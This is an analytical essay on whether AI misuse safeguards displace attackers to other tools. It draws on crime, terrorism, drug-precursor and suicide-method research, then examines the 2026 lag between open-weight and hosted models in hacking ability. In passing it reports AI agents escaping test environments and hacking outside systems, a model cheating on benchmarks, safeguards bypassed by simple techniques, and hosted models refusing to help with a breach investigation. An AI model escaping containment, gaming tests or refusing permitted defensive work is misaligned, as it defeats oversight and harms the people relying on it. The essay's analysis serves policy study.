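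The first figure means that 26% of the checks found some sign of movement, large or small, though people sometimes read it as the share of crime that moved. To learn how much crime moved, an evaluator has to compare crime counts. Suppose burglaries on a protected estate fall from 200 to 120 a year, while burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 300 to 320 and those in a distant comparison town stay level. The control has prevented 80 burglaries on the estate and displaced 20, for a net gain of 60. If burglaries in the surrounding streets had instead fallen to 290, diffusion would have raised the gain to 90.

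Guerette and Bowers could compare overall effects in this way for only 13 of the studies. Where crime had moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the original area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, concludes from this and other research that displacement is "the exception rather than the rule".

The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a loose standard. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing itself describes the percentages as a general guide. An evaluator who counts burglaries in neighbouring streets will also miss a burglar who takes up card fraud. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011)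 later pooled studies of policing in small areas, but 3ie, an organisation that assesses research for policymakers, gives that review a confidence rating of "low".

The review is still good evidence against assuming that every attacker who meets an obstacle will find a way round it, but it is a poor guide to how many will when the tool is software. Burglars who change neighbourhood have to travel and learn which houses are empty, and some won't bother. Switching AI models can take a few minutes, so c is often much lower. Diffusion may carry over better to AI misuse. Someone banned by one provider for fraud might wrongly assume that its competitors now know about them, and stop using chatbots for fraud altogether.

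### Metal detectors and other terrorist attacks

Terrorist groups resemble the attacker in the formula more than most burglars do, since they plan ahead and have several methods to choose from. In 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed. Landes studied only hijackings, but *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined what happened to other attacks.

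Enders and Sandler used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Intervention analysis adds a variable that changes when a policy begins. In simplified form, the number of attacks of type i in quarter t is

yᵢ,ₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ₁·y₁,ₜ₋₁ + bᵢ₂·y₂,ₜ₋₁ + … + dᵢ·Dₜ + error

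D is 0 before airports install metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so dᵢ measures how much the policy shifted attacks of type i. The b terms allow one type of attack to rise or fall in response to earlier attacks of another type. An economist who looked only at the equation for hijackings would see the benefit of the detectors but miss any substitution towards other types of attack.

After the detectors arrived, hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions (seizing a building and holding the people inside) rose. Stronger embassies had a similar long-run effect, reducing barricade missions but increasing assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which consisted of two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

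Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together. A control on one also reduces the others, much like diffusion of benefits. The fall in diplomatic incidents after airports installed metal detectors may be an example.

Displacement can leave victims worse off even when it reduces the number of attacks. The US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, reports Sandler's conclusion that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have meant fewer recorded incidents but "greater human costs" (NSF). In the example above, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time with the covered tool and 35% with the cheap substitute. The safeguard therefore increases expected harm if a successful attack with the substitute does more than about 1.7 times (0.60 / 0.35) as much damage as one with the covered tool.

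This does not make metal detectors a failure. In an earlier comparison of four policies, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged them the most successful. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, rates airport screening as "Promising", but the rating covers hijackings, not terrorism as a whole.

It is less certain how much of the rise in other attacks the detectors caused. The data include only about 20 quarters from before 1973, and there was no comparison group without metal detectors. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, which makes it harder to credit the detectors with the whole fall in hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says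 only that there "may" also be displacement.

Switching is probably easier for criminals who use AI models than it was for terrorists who gave up hijacking. The terrorists had to prepare a different operation, with new plans and often other skills, while criminals who switch models usually continue the same operation and have less to relearn. A second model may also produce almost the same phishing message as the first, whereas an assassination doesn't give a group what a hijacked aircraft does.

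### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Illegal drug markets show how quickly an organised business can find a new supplier. Makers of methamphetamine need precursors, chemicals that become part of the finished drug. The usual ones, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are also used in cold medicines and take large factories to make, so governments have tried to keep drug makers from getting them.

In mid-1995, US authorities cut off much of the supply of methamphetamine precursors. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. If the price peaked when purity was lowest, pure methamphetamine cost 13.5 times as much as before. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

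The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even while the drug was scarce.

Methamphetamine producers had already shown they could change ingredients. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* reported that they turned to pseudoephedrine tablets after the Drug Enforcement Administration began to regulate ephedrine. According to federal court records, one family in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of the tablets to methamphetamine dealers between August 1994 and June 1995.

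Dobkin and Nicosia later studied a milder control with Weinberg. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how producers responded to each new federal law by switching to sources of the chemicals that it left unregulated, until many relied on cold medicines from shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed laws on these medicines. Most of the laws limited how much a customer could buy and required identification.

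Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that already had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, removes nationwide trends, which matters here because the number of laboratories was already falling before most of the laws began.

The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police discovered in a state by 36%. The reduction was 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for those that could make between two and eight ounces at a time, and a statistically insignificant 22% for the largest. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter. They found no rise in price and no fall in arrests or in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients. Users were apparently getting methamphetamine from elsewhere,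 and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

The laws reduced the number of laboratories, which was a real benefit because laboratories leave toxic waste behind, but they didn't reduce drug consumption. Researchers who counted only laboratories would have judged the laws a clear success. An AI provider that counts only the accounts it has closed could likewise conclude that it has reduced misuse when it hasn't.

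Later evidence on prices partly conflicts with this. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), summarises a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr that found that prices rose by 30–35% near the Mexican border and 40–55% farthest from it. The study also estimates that imports from Mexican producers, who filled the gap in supply, removed 62–83% of the price increase the laws would otherwise have caused. Few studies measure so directly how much substitution weakens a control.

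Producers can respond in the same way when the law is stricter. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that a law requiring a prescription for the medicines reduced the number of small laboratories. They found no effect on prices and concluded that production may move out of state. Petruželka and Barták (2020) studied new rules in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, they found no change in overall arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the new rules, but more involvement of organised crime.

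Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. They classed 14 interventions as effective, with results lasting from months to seven years. The others failed because they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

These counts may slightly overstate how well the controls worked. Giommoni and colleagues list two separate successes in 1995, a federal law and the closure of a company that was diverting chemicals. The studies of each found that purity fell by about 70 percentage points, so they may well have measured the same fall. The reviewers also saw a high risk in seven of the 26 studies that some unrelated change had affected the results.

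More recent attempts have run into the same difficulty. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, reports that visible shipments of precursors fell after Mexico tightened its controls. But it warns that traffickers can mislabel cargo, bribe officials or change routes, so the fall is hard to interpret. Midgette and Reuter (2024) add that synthetic drugs are hard to control partly because producers can choose from so many precursors.

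### Household gas and suicide in Britain

The best-known evidence that people don't always switch methods concerns suicide. During the 1960s and 1970s, the household gas supply in England and Wales gradually became much less poisonous. People in despair have little in common with criminals, but criminologists saw this as a rare chance to learn what happens when a widely used method becomes unavailable to everyone.

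*The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they continued to rise in most other European countries. Domestic gas was the method in 40% of the suicides in 1963 and in almost none by 1975. Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity could prevent an act as strongly motivated as suicide, it should also prevent crimes, most of which have weaker motives.

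How much displacement there was depends on the years one compares. The psychologist Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives Clarke and Mayhew's figures for a longer period:

| | 1958 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides involving household gas | 2,637 | 8 | −2,629 |
| Suicides by all other methods | 2,661 | 3,936 | +1,275 |
| Total | 5,298 | 3,944 | −1,354 |

If the whole rise in deaths by other methods is attributed to displacement, it cancelled 48% of the fall in gas deaths. That figure looks too high, because most of the rise in the table had happened by 1963, before the main change in the gas supply. Between 1963 and 1975, deaths by other methods rose by only about 260, or roughly 11% of the fall in gas deaths. These figures are also death counts, not adjusted for population growth.

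There are other explanations for the increase. Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by other methods closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88, so some of these deaths may have had nothing to do with the gas supply. They thought, however, that the link with unemployment was complex and probably indirect.

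National totals also hide differences between groups. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that deaths by other methods rose markedly in some groups as gas deaths fell. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, re-examined rates for each method by age and sex from 1950 to 1975. Among women and younger men, a rise in one other method partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, deaths by that method rose only slightly, and deaths by all remaining methods fell. The substitute was more readily available to older men, so access to it was evidently not enough to make people use it.

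The results elsewhere were mixed. Total suicides did not fall in the same way in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide was already increasing in both countries, which hid the benefit, but they could not rule out displacement. Lester later found signs of displacement in the Netherlands but none in Scotland, Northern Ireland or Switzerland.

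Lester also reviewed a decade of his own team's studies on restricting access to suicide methods. In all 12 studies of restrictions that didn't involve firearms, deaths by the restricted method fell, and nine of the studies found no shift to other methods. In 19 analyses of firearms, fewer people died by firearm where guns were less available, but 12 also found more deaths by other methods. Most of these studies made simple statistical comparisons that could not exclude other causes.

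Lester suggests two reasons for the difference. The firearms studies mostly compared places where guns were common with places where they were somewhat less common, while the change in the gas supply removed a method almost completely. People may also find some alternatives much less acceptable than others. The cost c in the attacker's calculation can include this kind of reluctance, which an outsider listing the available substitutes would easily overlook.

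### Why some controls lasted

The change in the gas supply covered the whole market. Households could not order the old gas from another company, and the control worked without inspectors or cooperation from the people it protected. State laws on cold medicines, by contrast, covered only one way of making a drug that users could also get from Mexico. Few AI safeguards are as complete as the change in the gas supply. The closest is probably a software patch that every owner has installed.

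A government can sometimes restore the protection by controlling the substitute too. Giommoni and colleagues describe a 1989 US law that regulated a chemical used to make cocaine and reduced supply for one to two years. US production and exports of a direct replacement surged in the early 2000s, and regulators added it to the controls in 2006. The price of cocaine then doubled and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Studies that followed the market for up to eight years found little or no recovery. Other changes in the cocaine trade may explain part of this, but the effect lasted far longer than that of the first control.

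The equivalent for AI would be to bring open-weight models under the same rules as hosted ones. That might work for models that developers haven't released yet, but it would do much less about those already in circulation.

Profit also encourages people to look for substitutes. After the closure of one chemical supplier in 1995, thousands of drug buyers were willing to pay more, and anyone who found new precursors could earn a great deal. A suicidal crisis is often brief, and nobody made money by offering an alternative to household gas. Among AI users, organised fraud is more like the drug market. A teenager who asks a chatbot for something cruel in a moment of anger is in some ways closer to the household gas case, and a refusal may be enough to stop them.

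Software differs from all four older cases because it is easy to copy. In the earlier example, an attacker who planned a single attack gave up because the substitute took 35 to set up and 5 to use. Suppose a professional does the setup, which is worthwhile for twenty attacks, and then publishes the result with simple instructions. Everyone else can now skip the setup and spend only the 5. The expected benefit of an attack is 35, so their expected gain rises from −5 to 30, and everyone who had given up now has a reason to switch. By contrast, a terrorist group that plans a kidnapping doesn't make the next one nearly effortless for other groups, and a drug producer with a new source of precursors still has to buy more for every batch.

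Drug producers need a constant supply of chemicals, so the US government could disrupt the market more than once. Methamphetamine became less pure after new controls in 1989, 1995 and 1997, even though producers had adapted each time. An attacker who has downloaded a model has no such supply to interrupt. If an adequate model is already public, replacing a software tool may therefore take less than the four months that the price of methamphetamine took to recover. If none is public, the wait depends on how soon a developer publishes one.

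Copying makes software easy to get, but an attacker may still need a suitable computer, some skill and a lot of patience to use it, and a fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money. If a task also requires a scarce material or a trusted account, a copied model replaces only part of what the attacker has lost, and the older cases become a better guide.

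## How long a restricted capability stays out of reach

An attacker's wait for an adequate open-weight model depends on the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted models and appearing in open-weight ones. For hacking skills, most estimates from 2026 are between four and seven months.

### How evaluators measure the lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, an evaluator gives both the same tests, finds an earlier hosted model that scored about as well as a new open-weight model, and counts the months between their releases. If an open-weight model released in June matches a hosted model released in February, the lag is four months.

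Matching models by score gives only a rough estimate of the lag. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability, on which the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That lies between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Matching Kimi with Gemini gives a lag of five months, while matching it with GPT-5, which is slightly closer in score, gives more than eight. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi. An average over several models is more reliable than any single match.

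### Measured lags in hacking and in general ability

The most detailed figures on hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight were at the level of an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

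AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks.

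Based on both tests, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but extra attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

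The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

CAISI compares models with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. From all the results together, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each task. In its simplest form, the relationship is

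odds of success = 10^((θ − b)/400)

A model with an even chance of solving a task has odds of 1. If its ability rises by 100 points, the odds become 1.78, a 64% chance of success. If it rises by 400 points, they become 10, a 91% chance. With this method, an evaluator can compare two models that didn't take all the same tests, though the result is less certain when there are few tests.

Epoch AI has published several estimates at different dates, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists. The table sets them beside the others.

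| Estimate | What the evaluators compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General ability of models that fit on a consumer graphics card | Up to a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 70 narrow tasks | 4–5 months |
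| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network, GLM-5.2 only | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reading photographs of half-built furniture | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, index of several benchmarks | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

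These estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability grew slightly. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. The evaluators used different tests, and a developer can catch up in one skill while falling behind in others.

The lag also depends on when an evaluator measures it. It is shortest just after a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one does. For example, if the lag is four months on release day, the next leading open model arrives two months later, and hosted models keep improving in the meantime, the lag reaches six months just before the new release and averages five. The gaps between releases were short in the summer of 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as the key open-weight releases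 of June, July and August.

Estimates also differ in their starting point. Evaluators usually count from a hosted model's release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also by Nathan Lambert, put the usual delay at 6 to 18 months, counting from when a capability first exists inside a closed laboratory. That figure can be right even if the lag between public releases is only four months.

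Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, or its training data may contain the answers, and either makes the lag look shorter than it is. In CAISI's tests on a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because the test is harder, but CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker there than Opus 4.6, which matched it on hacking.

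Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model completes each step of an attack 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes 32 steps in a row 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. A real attacker can retry a failed step, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, this effect may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on the network than on narrow tasks. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

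The delay also depends on the attacker's skill and hardware. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best out of them, but many attackers would get less out of them than AISI did. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few individuals own, though they can rent them. For someone who uses only a home computer, Epoch AI's estimate of up to a year is more relevant, but it is more than a year old and may no longer hold.

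However, the lag can overstate what an attacker loses by using an open-weight model if hosted models would refuse their requests. CAISI tested the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. If those safeguards work, an open-weight model may be the most useful tool the attacker can find, even when it is six months behind.

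### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Events in 2026 provided something like a natural experiment. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also from April, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps.

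At first, open-weight models fell well short of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Some commentators already thought the restriction was pointless. In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. Writing that week in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read it as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine these capabilities to well-meaning users.

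Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best hosted models did so on an average of 20. On AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

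On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the new model scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, rather than training a new model from scratch, so the lag in this one skill shrank by months in about nine weeks.

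Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that came close to it on this benchmark. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites a similar result, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. By then, the leading hosted models had improved, with Claude Mythos 5 scoring 78% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 77%.

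Other tests leave more doubt about whether GLM-5.3 had caught up. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts it where the best hosted models stood six to seven months earlier. That means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, if the months are counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement. It means March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos, if they are counted back from Epoch AI's estimate in mid-October. The security company Irregular tried GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some of its correct answers by cheating,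 which is a reason to be careful with its scores generally.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

In April, Lambert argued in Interconnects that the alarm about an open-weight Mythos was exaggerated, partly because an attacker needs software that gives the model suitable tools and a great many chips, as well as the weights. He guessed that a model of this class might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 advanced chips, costing about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these numbers were rough, and the barrier turned out to be lower. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess, and Z.ai sells access to it for $4.40 per million output tokens.

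Lambert went further on 6 October. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, he wrote, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden jump. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and more than a month after its weights were released there was little public sign of much change. He added that people who warned of crippling attacks had made a testable prediction, and that it seemed to be failing.

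A quiet September does not show that Mythos was never very dangerous, because the delay may have worked. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that still contained the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners later found. By the time GLM-5.3 was released, defenders had been repairing software for almost five months. To tell whether the delay worked, someone would have to estimate how many of the flaws that attackers could have exploited with GLM-5.3 defenders had already fixed. A month is also a short time to judge by, since an organised group may need longer to build a new tool into its work.

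Later in October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws, including in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it: "I'm not sure fine is the right word." He now expected a costly, forced change in how the industry maintains software. So far the chaos had been confined to companies running large digital products, though he thought this could change.

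Anthropic's researchers think the same events confirm their warnings. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models as capable as Mythos Preview have now reached malicious actors. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. They argue that this significantly increases what attackers can do, though they grant that defenders benefit too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that such open models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both companies compete with Z.ai, so their claims call for outside confirmation. CAISI partly supports their account, as it also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

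Brockman and Lambert both speak of acceleration, so they mostly disagree about how much of it society can absorb. Lambert objects to stronger language, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He finds the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to side with Lambert. Criminal hacking with open models might cost billions of dollars, but people would see the damage as it happened and could respond, so they can wait for evidence. That seems right for theft and disruption that victims notice, but less convincing for espionage, where an attacker may go undetected for years, or for an attack on a hospital, where a response comes too late for some patients.

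### What can be attributed to open weights

To blame an open-weight model for an attack, an investigator has to show that the attacker used AI and that the model was open. Even then, the open weights mattered only if the attacker could not have done as well with a hosted model or older methods. Few of the events of 2026 pass even the first part of this test.

The most striking attacks of the summer came from the systems of companies that develop hosted models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, describes the models involved as frontier models still in development. These incidents show what advanced models can do, but withholding every open-weight model would not have prevented them. Axios also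 reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model act, and an open-source agent can work with a hosted model, so we can't tell from that description alone which kind of model the attackers used.

Black October is hard to interpret for a different reason. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is what defenders are supposed to do with these models. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A surge in disclosures could therefore be a sign of repair, danger, or both. Lambert also mentions a major security breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the last days of October, but he points out that the industry has long had such thefts and is a poor indicator of new harm.

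According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. How reassuring this is depends on how often investigators can identify the model used. If they can do so in 5% of cases, the chance of no identifications is 60% after ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 (0.95¹⁰) and 8% after 50. On that assumption, the lack of attributions is decent evidence against a large wave of attacks but almost none against a handful. The 5% figure is invented, and the rate after a few weeks could be lower because investigations take time.

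### Lag and preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best hosted models. The lag protects users only if those defenders finish their repairs before it ends.

Let L be the lag, a the time before a defender gets access to the hosted model, r the time needed to find and repair a flaw, and d the time until users have the repair installed. The defender finishes before attackers get an equivalent model only if

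a + r + d < L

Suppose an open model matches a restricted one after a lag of five months, and organisations need two months to repair flaws and one to install the repairs. An organisation with access from the first day finishes two months before the open model appears. One that gets access after two months finishes just as the open model appears, or a month late if the lag shrinks to four months. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic was adding to its programme in June were in about this position, since less than three months remained before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's own two-week delay would be far too short for a full cycle of repairs in this example, though partners could have dealt with a few urgent flaws.

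The time until installation, d, can itself be dangerous, because attackers can learn from a published fix that there was a flaw to look for. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Lambert notes that such an attack is only one step in a longer operation, but the result suggests that developers can expose users by publishing a fix some time before delivering it. Developers can shorten that gap regardless of the lag between hosted and open models.

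A longer lag also hurts defenders without trusted-partner access, because they too must wait for the open-weight model. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both similar capabilities. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in them, but it has also needed one itself. When OpenAI's models breached its systems in the summer, the leading American models refused to help with the investigation, Axios reports, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

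## Which tools attackers are seen to use

By autumn 2026, attackers could download a capable hacking model that no company monitors. The evidence on whether they prefer such models is patchy. Investigators keep finding attackers using hosted models, often alongside other tools, but criminals on underground forums increasingly recommend open-weight models.

### What the model providers report

Large providers regularly report the misuse they find. OpenAI (2025) says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The two figures aren't comparable because a network can contain many accounts. Both include only users whom the companies caught.

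OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the attackers OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to be using several AI models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that it wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had recently flagged an actor that OpenAI had disrupted earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added eight case studies in February and repeated that an operation may use different models at different stages.

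*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers use a given tool, but they do show how attackers divide work between tools. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the real people whom the studio paid to make the apps look authentic, and a third model edited the pictures. If Claude had refused, the studio would have needed to replace only one part of its system.

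Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in these operations. It attributes this to their stronger safeguards, which is plausible, but Fable had been public only since June, and some attackers may have used a competitor's models instead.

Google has a somewhat wider view because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches. Mandiant's investigators can in principle find traces of any company's model, or of a model the attacker ran themselves. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, described attackers starting to use AI-enabled malware in live operations. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers using AI on an industrial scale, based on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Google's Gemini models and other research.

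### What researchers outside the providers find

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, part of a June 2026 report by the security company ReliaQuest, concludes that criminals' more lasting preference is moving towards open-weight models without safeguards. Forum users accept weaker results from these models because the models behave predictably, run privately and don't depend on a provider that might cut off a session. ReliaQuest doesn't say how many forums or posts it read, so the size of the shift is unknown.

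But Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require considerable expertise and computing power (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026)).

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, had more direct evidence in August. Coding programs such as Claude Code and Gemini log users' requests on their computers, and some attackers had accidentally exposed their logs online. The hackers in these logs used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Most had little reason to switch, since they could usually get past the models' refusals.

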